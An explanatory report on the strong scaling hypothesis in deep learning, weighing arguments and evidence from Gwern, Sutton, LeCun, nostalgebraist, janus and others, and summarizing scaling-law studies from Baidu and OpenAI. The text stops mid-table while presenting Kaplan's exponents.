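# The Strong Scaling Hypothesis in Deep Learning: The Evidence For and Against in the GPT-4 Era

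## What the strong scaling hypothesis claims

The strong scaling hypothesis holds that artificial intelligence could reach human level by scaling up a kind of neural network that researchers already have. Training ever larger versions of it, with data and computing power to match, would be enough to produce ever more general intelligence. The claim became seriously debated after 2020, when OpenAI enlarged an existing language model more than a hundredfold and found that the new model could do things the old one could not. Most critics accept that larger models perform better, but deny that scaling alone leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

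### Networks, tokens and loss

A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and sends on a result. The weights are the network's parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. A network's architecture is the way its units are connected. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 whose central operation, self-attention, lets the network draw on any earlier part of a text when it processes the current part.

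Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first, general stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and at every point assigns a probability to each possible next token. A learning algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the sequence itself supplies the target (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024, *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*). After "the cat jumped on the", for example, the right answer is whatever word follows. Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training, for example with practice at following instructions, or with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and receives a reward for good results.

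Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before token i)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With logarithms to base 2, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit per token, and a model that always gives it one eighth has a loss of 3. No model can reach 0, because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss that no model could remove is the irreducible loss, and scaling can only shrink the rest.

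Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Using 100 times the compute can therefore mean training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data, rather than a model 100 times as large.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The debate developed around OpenAI's GPT series. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion, 117 times as many, in much the same architecture. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen puts the model's training compute at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 operations.

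GPT-3 wrote better prose than GPT-2, but Gwern was most struck by its ability to do a task after a user put a few worked examples into the input. It could translate, do simple arithmetic and unscramble anagrams this way, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training compute. Outsiders could compare its results with GPT-3's but could not tell how much extra scale had produced the difference.

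### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis concerns neural networks (NNs) with a scalable architecture, such as self-attention, that works fairly uniformly across many kinds of data. Once researchers have found such an architecture, he writes, they can "simply train ever larger NNs and ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". He expects this behaviour to emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on everything in its training. Powerful networks would then be scaled-up weak ones, in the same way that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains.

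Gwern contrasted this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind, as he read it, expected general intelligence to require the right algorithms, which researchers would have to invent and tune piece by piece until they had something equivalent to the modules of a mammalian brain. Each piece would be very large and could scale. Compute would matter a great deal, partly as a tool for finding the algorithms. The label is Gwern's, and he inferred DeepMind's view as an outsider from its remarks and projects. Both hypotheses involve enormous models, but they differ on whether important inventions are still missing.

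The vocabulary is not settled. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same two labels for a different contrast. Their weak version is only that loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows, and their strong version adds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. Someone could accept both and still think that AGI needs a new invention. In high-performance computing, "strong scaling" instead means how much the time to solve a fixed problem drops as one adds processors.

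### Moravec and Sutton

The dispute over whether AI is held back by hardware or by ideas is decades older than GPT-3. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in the early 1970s that the computers of the time were far too weak even for simple vision in real time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought existing computers were sufficient and that the missing part was theory. McCarthy joked that supplying it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

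Moravec tried to quantify the shortfall, most famously in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The human retina performs about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by this estimate matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

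There are two reasons to be cautious about this number. Moravec's first estimate, in 1974, was a hundred times lower. The number is also an estimate of the speed needed to run a human-like program, rather than the compute needed to train one. Moravec recognized the difference. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the machines in the robots, to work through big training sets and then copy the result into cheap hardware.

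Two decades later, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the same conclusion from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit growing computation have repeatedly, and by a wide margin, beaten methods built on human knowledge. Built-in knowledge, he writes, helps at first but later holds back progress. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. General methods also won in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and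 shapes.

This is close to the strong scaling hypothesis and easily confused with it. Sutton argues that the methods that win over the long run are those that keep improving as compute grows, and he names two, search and learning. He does not claim that the field already has the last method it will need, so a researcher who is still looking for a better general learning algorithm can agree with the whole essay.

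### Four claims in one

This report divides the hypothesis into four claims because evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Proponents do not usually divide it this way.

1. The loss claim: loss keeps falling as networks, data and compute grow together.
2. The ability claim: lower loss keeps bringing new abilities, up to general intelligence.
3. The method claim: no new kind of architecture or training method is needed on the way.
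4. The reach claim: the scale it takes is one that people can actually build and pay for.

The loss claim is the easiest to test. It would be in doubt if a larger model, competently trained on enough data, predicted text no better than its predecessor. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say sceptics often expect this flattening soon. GPT-3 was a test of the claim. Gwern had suspected, from the results of several earlier models, that the curves were beginning to bend and that scaling beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, but GPT-3 passed that size and stayed on the forecast trend. Diminishing returns do not refute the claim, because the fitted curves already predict that each further drop in loss requires a larger increase in scale than the last. A levelling-off close to the irreducible loss would not refute it either, though researchers can only estimate what that loss is.

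The ability claim would fail if loss kept falling from model to model while some broad kind of task that people can do stayed out of reach, when tested on fresh questions that could not have been in the training data. Gwern lists this among the reasons to doubt pretraining, because a network might absorb more and more facts and surface detail without ever learning to reason. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the claim is unfalsifiable as it stands, because its proponents do not say which abilities will appear at which scale, so they can always say a missing ability will appear at the next size up. Gwern more or less grants that such predictions are missing. On whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would arrive when they did, he writes, "Not that I know of." The objection is much weaker against a proponent who names a test and a scale in advance.

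The method claim depends heavily on what counts as new. An architecture that reaches the same result with less compute does not contradict the claim. Gwern sees the transformer this way. He thinks recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, would probably have worked too, but with much more compute. The claim would be weakened if ever larger transformers leveled off at poor performance on a task while a system with some different component succeeded with similar compute.

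Whether reasoning models support the strong scaling hypothesis depends on whether the hypothesis covers reinforcement learning. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out long chains of thought before they answer, so part of their ability comes from a stage after pretraining. If the hypothesis is about pretraining alone, these models are evidence that pretraining was not enough. But Gwern's essay describes a broader version, in which a transformer 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on text, video and robotics data, is the core of an agent that learns by reinforcement across thousands of tasks. On that version, reasoning models support the hypothesis because they combine known methods at larger scale.

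The reach claim fails if the trends are sound but the text, chips, electricity or money run out first. Gwern thought this possible, since training might need more text than exists or inconceivably large networks. Cost did not worry him in 2020. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, and that a version 100 times larger would still cost no more than about one per cent of the Manhattan Project. Fortune (2025) has since described hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it. Investors are therefore willing to pay for scale, but because the hypothesis specifies no final size, it is unclear how close this spending comes to the scale required. If the money did run out, the ability and method claims would be untested at the scale that matters rather than refuted.

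### Weaker statements that stand in for the hypothesis

The claim that bigger models are better often replaces the strong scaling hypothesis in argument, but it is much easier to defend. It covers the loss claim and part of the ability claim, over the range of sizes that developers have already tried, and few critics dispute it. More careful versions are also weaker than the hypothesis. Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. One can accept that judgement about the next few steps in scale without any view on whether they end at general intelligence. The substitution is tempting because loss curves are the most regular evidence available. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that hardly anyone would care about those curves if they had no connection to what models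 can do.

Critics also substitute a different claim for the strong hypothesis, namely that scaling large language models (LLMs) is enough to reach human-level AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune reported. He may well be right, but the strong hypothesis could still be true, because Gwern's definition allows for any scalable architecture and for data other than text. An argument that text is too limited to produce a mind counts against scaling language models. To count against the strong hypothesis, it would also have to apply to a very large network trained on video and on its own actions.

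### Who has held which view

In 2020, Gwern named two people at OpenAI as believers in the hypothesis: Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who soon left to co-found the rival company Anthropic. Sutskever held that the field had had the ideas all along, but researchers had lacked data, compute, and the conviction that existing methods would work with enough of both. When Gwern first took an interest in AI, in 2004, he thought the arguments for scaling looked like numerology, but in 2020 he wrote, "I was wrong and they were right".

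The best-known opponents had different objections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI and that the field needed new architectures, which directly contradicts the method claim. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agreed that most learning has to happen without labels, but he objected to predicting raw data such as individual words or pixels. The alternative he has worked on, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into a more abstract form and predicts in that form. He envisages a second system beside it that learns from the consequences of its own actions. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, questioned how intelligence was being measured. He defined it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so high scores after exposure to a vast number of examples are weak evidence of it. He designed a set of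 visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure that efficiency.

Some of these positions have since changed. Transformer quotes Sutskever as calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and saying that the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Amodei has kept his position, and Fortune reported in March 2025 that he thought AGI "could come as early as 2026".

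Academic opinion was sceptical at the time. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent worked mainly in academia, 19 per cent were in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Respondents could choose which topics to answer. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76 per cent figure may come from a smaller, self-selected group.

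Among those who did answer on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, which large neural networks do without. This suggests that the doubts were mostly about the method claim. The survey is good evidence of what academics believed in the months before March 2025, but weaker evidence about who is right. The phrase "current approaches" is vague, and respondents could take it to include reinforcement learning or not. Gwern had also complained in 2020 that the same profession failed to foresee GPT-3 and learned nothing from the failure.

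In 2026, supporters and critics of the hypothesis could both cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports a talk at Stanford in which he said that "betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me". He pointed to an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture as a sign that language models can produce new knowledge. He also acknowledged that on very long tasks that require good judgement, they "seem much worse than people".

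Marcus quotes the other remark, with some omissions, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman says "I bet there is another new architecture to find" and expects it to be as large a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Marcus takes this as a retreat from Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and as a sign that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling.

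That reading goes further than the quotation, in which Altman speaks only of a gain. If transformers mainly reduced the compute needed to match LSTMs, as Gwern believes, then another step like it would reduce the compute needed for scaling without contradicting the method claim. If transformers could do things no LSTM could do at any size, Altman was predicting the kind of invention that is necessary under the weak hypothesis. It is unclear from the passage Marcus quotes which of these Altman meant, or whether he thinks AGI requires the discovery.

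## Theoretical arguments that predicting text could produce general ability

Supporters of the strong scaling hypothesis think lower loss leads to general intelligence because of what predicting text requires. People write about physics, quarrels, plans and proofs, so a perfect predictor of their writing would have to work out much of what they know. Many critics accept this about a perfect predictor but doubt that anyone can build a network that comes close enough to one.

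### How prediction could lead to reasoning

Gwern calls this argument the pretraining thesis and explains it by describing one training run. He measures loss in bits per character rather than per token. His figures are illustrative and come from his experience with small networks that predict one character at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 values of a byte are equally likely |
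| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough grammar and word order for sentences to make sense |
| 1–2 | Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's estimate for a human reader |

A network trained to predict text learns simple, frequent patterns first. It learns letter frequencies almost at once, because they are simple and every character is evidence about them. Spelling takes longer, because there are many thousands of words and any particular one appears only occasionally. Once the network has learned the easy patterns, only facts or reasoning can reduce its remaining errors. For example, a model has a higher loss if it predicts that ice cream in a freezer will "melt", or if it loses track of whether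 a character is alive.

These later lessons barely lower the average loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned about gender would give "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so predicting the pronoun perfectly would lower the loss by about 0.014 bits per character. Gwern estimates the gain at under 0.02, and thinks the remaining errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. He argues that the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence.

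Gwern argues that a network can avoid reasoning by memorizing only while there is little data. A table of tens of thousands of sums may take no more room in a network than a general method of addition, and it is easier to learn. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a large enough body of text contains too many different sums to store. At some point the general method takes less room than storing the sums, and training favours it.

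Gwern then asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicted every string of text as well as a person does. His figure of 0.7 bits per character for human prediction is uncertain. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a text and estimated a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, which puts Gwern's figure near the bottom. Gwern also found hardly any human scores on the texts used to test the GPT models.

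A bigger difficulty is that loss is an average, so a model can make up for poor reasoning by knowing more names, dates and quotations than any person. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's dialogue between an invented Believer and Skeptic, the Skeptic says that models already beat people at predicting the next token. If that was true in 2023, matching the average human loss is not enough for human-level intelligence. Gwern's condition is far stricter, because it requires the model to do as well as a person on *every* string. It avoids this objection, but an average loss cannot show whether a model meets it.

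Gwern calls the thesis "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him and felt like a magic trick. Computer science has other methods that solve every problem in principle but are useless because they would need impossibly large computers, such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Pretraining might have been another such method, for example if abstract thought had needed a different architecture. GPT-3 changed his mind, so his confidence is based more on an experiment than on the argument.

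### Does loss fall fast enough to matter?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke the case for scaling into four premises in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021):

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, without new conceptual advances.
2. It could keep falling all the way to the irreducible loss.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics, for example, or imitate both sides of a debate between leading economists.
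4. Falling loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

He accepted the first three but rejected the fourth, because the others could all be true even if each noticeable gain in intelligence required 100 orders of magnitude more scale. The abilities that matter might also emerge only when the loss is so close to its irreducible minimum that the differences are too small to measure. Gwern's pronoun example strengthens this second objection, since by Gwern's own account the deepest abilities reduce the loss the least.

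Supporters reply that an affordable increase in scale had already made GPT-3 smarter than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist thought this evidence was weak. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with worked examples in its input did about as well as BERT-Large, a model one five-hundredth its size that had been fine-tuned on each task. He argued that either the examples had failed to bring out most of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added very little.

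He also doubted that GPT-3 learned new tasks from such examples. Another pseudonymous writer, janus, had examined its translations from French and found that with a poor prompt the model often did not attempt to translate. Once the prompt was clear, further examples did not improve the results. The model could already translate, and the examples had mostly made clear that translation was the task. Larger models are better at identifying the task from a prompt, which partly explains why scores rise with size.

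Nostalgebraist expected scaling to make errors rarer but no less absurd. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in a hospital wing, before the text turns into a bland film review. He predicted that GPT-4 would make such errors less often, and that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, so that "little will come of it".

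The essay is an unfinished draft, and when he published it he no longer endorsed all of it. He had written that abilities improve gradually, with almost no sudden jumps. He then added a note that early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, showed some jumps at around 100 billion parameters. The forecast about reasoning looks worse now that Altman can cite an OpenAI model that disproved a mathematical conjecture. This result does not settle premise 4, because reinforcement learning may have contributed as much to it as lower loss did.

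### Is compression intelligence?

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a suitable code uses fewer bits for likely tokens than for unlikely ones. The loss is the average code length per token. Patel's Believer argues that training therefore pushes a model toward the most efficient compression of its data, and that the most efficient compression of a physics textbook is an understanding of physics. As evidence that training finds deep structure, he says that models trained on computer code become better at reasoning in ordinary language.

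The Skeptic replies that intelligence includes the ability to compress, but that the compressed result is not itself intelligent. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and knowing it afterward did not make him more intelligent. Likewise, knowing some biology does not make a modern reader more intelligent than Plato. In a language model, the training algorithm did the compressing, so good compression is evidence of the algorithm's intelligence and may be only weak evidence of the finished network's.

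This is a good objection to treating loss as a measure of intelligence, but it does not show that the network cannot find new patterns. Finding out would require testing whether a trained model, with its weights fixed, can work out a rule it has not encountered before. GPT-3's use of worked examples looked like such a test until janus's translation results made it ambiguous. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus still thought GPT-3 had some real ability of this kind, because it could pick up a character's personality or a story's premise from earlier in the same text.

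Nostalgebraist answered that a program can compress text without understanding it. He could not summarize an advanced treatise on algebraic geometry, but an ordinary file-compression program would still make the file much smaller. A language model might use the grammar and style it has mastered to store large amounts of material it has not mastered, then blend that material into text that resembles reasoning.

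Janus and nostalgebraist interpreted the same experiment differently. Janus had asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28 per cent of the time with a plain description, 50 per cent with ten examples, and 76 per cent when the request looked like programming documentation. Janus took this to mean that the model had learned to sort but could not always use that ability. Nostalgebraist suspected that it was averaging over partly memorized programming tutorials. Testing longer lists would help distinguish these explanations, because a real sorting method would also work on lengths that never appear in tutorials.

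### Smooth loss, sudden skills

Premise 4 would be easier to judge with a theory of how skills relate to loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes one to explain why average loss falls smoothly while some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The theory assumes that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. It also assumes that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the usefulness of quanta follows a power law, so that a few are needed constantly and a very large number are needed rarely.

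If the k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant, then a model that has learned the first n quanta has a reducible loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α. Suppose α = 1, and the model loses one bit wherever it lacks the quantum it needs and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss then falls smoothly, from 0.39 bits after one quantum to 0.058 after ten and 0.006 after a hundred. Learning the tenth quantum lowers the average only from 0.064 to 0.058 bits, but on the 0.6 per cent of the text that depends on that quantum, the loss falls from one bit to zero, so a user who cares about that skill sees a sudden improvement.

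Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task that satisfies their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each, the network must determine whether three particular bits in a string contain an odd or even number of ones. As they increased the network's size or the amount of data, the network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while average loss fell smoothly.

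The evidence from real language models is weaker. The team tested seven models from the Pythia family, which were trained on the same data at different sizes. In the six smallest, loss fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.083, so ten times the parameters lowers loss by about 17 per cent. The team left out the largest model, which did not fit the curve. On some tokens, loss dropped suddenly at one size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens, loss fell at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those tokens depend on many quanta.

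They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model seemed to predict them. If each group is a quantum, the group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is consistent with the theory but also with many others. They say that their riskiest assumption is probably that the quanta are separate, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

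If the theory is right, a model learns a skill when that skill becomes the most useful one left to learn for predicting text, and it learns sooner the skills that help predict the training text more often. The model would be late to learn a kind of reasoning that rarely improves prediction, however valuable that reasoning is to people, which is close to nostalgebraist's fear. Developers could get the model to learn such a skill earlier by training it on text where the skill is needed more often.

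### Do errors compound?

LeCun has argued that the way language models write prevents them from being reliable at any size. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and treat each as part of the input for the next. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as

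P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

and adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The formula gives these probabilities:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A larger model may have a lower per-token error rate, e, but reducing e tenfold only lets it write answers about ten times as long with the same reliability. Janus used the same arithmetic to argue for scaling, because a modest gain in per-token accuracy can make a model reliable at a task it almost always failed before. If a task takes 100 tokens, a model with a 10 per cent error rate almost never completes it, a model with a 1 per cent rate completes it more than a third of the time, and a model with a 0.1 per cent rate usually completes it.

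The formula assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but says that these assumptions need testing on real systems. LeCun has conceded in an interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The assumption that errors cannot be corrected matters more. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* notes that a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, then identify and correct the mistake, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

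If a chain of reasoning has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and cannot recover, the chance that it is still on track after 1,000 steps is close to zero. If a chain that has gone wrong instead has a 20 per cent chance of recovering at each step, the chance that it is on track levels off at 0.20/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 95 per cent, however long it runs. The recovery rate is made up, and a real model may fail to notice the errors that matter most.

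LeCun's objection fits early base models fairly well. Janus observed that GPT-3 could not backtrack from a mistake unless the prompt gave it a way to, and that it treated its own wrong guesses as established facts. The objection fits reasoning models less well. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) cites tests on four sets of mathematics problems in which longer chains of reasoning did better than a majority vote over several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. If errors only accumulated, the longer chains should have done worse. LeCun still called autoregressive models "doomed" at New York University in September 2025 and offered his own architecture, JEPA, as the alternative, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

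### Text and the physical world

Another objection is that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text describes. A child learns what happens to a dropped cup by dropping cups. Writers leave out most of this knowledge because their readers already have it.

The pretraining thesis partly explains how a model could learn about the physical world from text. What people write depends on how the world works, so a model that misses physical facts predicts slightly worse. But this reasoning applies only to knowledge that improves prediction. How firmly to grip a wet glass barely affects what people write, so a model could come close to the irreducible loss on text without knowing it. Gwern mentions SayCan, in which a language model planned the steps for a real robot to fetch a can of Coke, often successfully. That is good evidence that text teaches something about how to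 act in a kitchen, though planning to pick up a can is easier to learn from text than the movement itself.

The strong hypothesis does not restrict training to text, so supporters can add video and robot data. But Liu and colleagues argue that video alone may not be enough. Developers usually train video models to predict the next frame, which does little to make them track objects that have gone out of view. When such an object reappears, the model would have to reconstruct everything that happened to it in the meantime. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why generated video often breaks the laws of physics.

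### Problems that need many steps in order

That reconstruction is an example of what Liu and colleagues call an inherently serial problem. In their Sudoku analogy, ten people could share the work of an easy puzzle because many squares can be filled in independently. In a hard puzzle, each square depends on others, so extra people do not help, even if the total computation is the same.

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Making it wider adds work to each layer but doesn't add steps. Roughly, Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of manageable width can solve it with a number of layers that grows only as some power of the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of layers grew as the square of the logarithm, for instance, an input of a million items would need about 400. Inherently serial problems can't be solved this way, and a shallow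 network would have to be exponentially wide to solve them. One example they give is Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes according to eight simple rules. To find the state of a cell after a thousand updates, one generally has to work through the updates in order.

Experiments with simulated robots also suggest that depth can matter more than width. In one test, where a humanoid figure had to learn to move, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096 units, which was half as deep but 16 times as wide. Scaling studies usually report model size and compute as single numbers, which don't distinguish depth from width.

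Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has limits. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, but most cases in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer is often good enough. It also assumes that some problems solvable in reasonable time cannot be solved efficiently in parallel, which is widely believed in complexity theory but unproven.

It also does not rule out transformers as the basis of general intelligence. When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token goes back in as input to another pass through all the layers, so a longer chain of reasoning allows more sequential computation. This is possible because the model writes one token at a time, which LeCun regards as the defect. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, diffusion models do not gain serial power in this way, although they also appear to work step by step, starting from noise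 and refining it over many rounds.

The argument therefore counts against a version of the hypothesis in which ever wider networks answer hard questions in a single pass, but it is compatible with one in which developers also scale up the length of reasoning. Even then, steps that depend on one another must run in order, and adding chips does not eliminate the delay, so serial problems could limit what a very large system can do in practice.

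### The comparison with primate brains

Gwern's remark that human brains look like scaled-up primate brains has some support in neuroscience. Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons in the brains of different species, and Patel reports her finding that the human brain has about as many as expected for a primate brain of its mass. In rodents and insectivores, larger brains have far fewer neurons than their mass would suggest. Patel's Believer concludes that primates happened to evolve an architecture that scales well, and compares it to the transformer, which improves more with scale than older networks did. He adds that chimpanzees also make embarrassing mistakes, and that roughly tripling brain size "plus some finetuning" was enough to fix them.

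Taken at face value, the counts show that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. This does not mean that the neurons are connected as in other primates, or that their number alone explains the difference in ability. Elsewhere in the dialogue, the Believer also credits language with setting off a process in which genes and culture changed together. If so, part of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from what people learn from each other rather than from brain size.

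The analogy with primate brains also fits the weak scaling hypothesis. According to Gwern, DeepMind's researchers in 2020 saw no sharp line between humans and other animals, and expected that getting from rat-level to human-level intelligence would mainly require making the system larger. But they thought nobody yet had the algorithms for rat-level intelligence. Primate brains make it more plausible that some architecture can reach human intelligence largely by growing, but they aren't evidence that the transformer is such an architecture.

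## Measurements of training loss

Researchers have tested the loss claim more directly than any other part of the strong scaling hypothesis. Between 2017 and 2023, several teams trained networks of many sizes, fitted curves to their losses and in some cases used the curves to predict how a much larger model would perform. Loss mostly fell smoothly over the ranges they measured. But the teams disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data, and one widely used set of fitted constants turned out to be wrong.

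### What a power law is

When one quantity follows a power law in another, multiplying the second by a given factor always multiplies the first by a fixed factor too. For loss L and training compute C, the law is

L = k / C^α

where k and α are positive constants. If the exponent α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase takes off 11 per cent of what is left. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

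log L = log k − α log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore plot their results on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for multiplication by the same number, and check whether the points lie on a line.

A short straight line is weak evidence for a power law, since most smooth curves look straight over a small enough range. The line also cannot continue forever, because the loss cannot fall below the irreducible loss. Researchers can allow for this by adding a constant to the formula and fitting the power law only to the loss above that constant.

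### Baidu's experiments on four kinds of task

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published an early large study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took subsets of training sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, each subset about twice as large as the last. For each subset, they searched for the model size that worked best, then measured its error on held-out data. In all four fields, error fell as a power law in the amount of training data.

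| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error, if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would mean that halving the loss takes four times or twice the data, respectively. The measured exponents for language were much further from these predictions than those for images or speech.

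Changing the architecture hardly affected the exponent. Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, another kind of recurrent network, and both improved at almost exactly the same rate as data grew. Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If this held generally, a new architecture would reduce the data needed by a fixed factor but would never change how fast models improve, which fits the method claim. However, the language comparison covered only recurrent networks, so it could not show whether another design would do better.

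On the largest portions, the errors drifted above the line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor tuning, and adjusting the training settings closed much of the gap. They recommend the same check. The check is sensible engineering, but it makes the loss claim harder to refute, because a real flattening would at first look like bad tuning.

Individual models stopped benefiting from more data once they were too small for it. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues expected every learning curve to end in a region where only irreducible error remains, but none of their curves for real tasks had reached it.

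### Kaplan's scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, extended this work to transformers and varied model size and compute as well as the amount of data. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. These counts exclude embedding parameters, which convert tokens into vectors, because including them obscured the trend.

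| What limits the model | Exponent | Range covered | Effect of an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | Six orders of magnitude | Doubling lowers loss by 5% |
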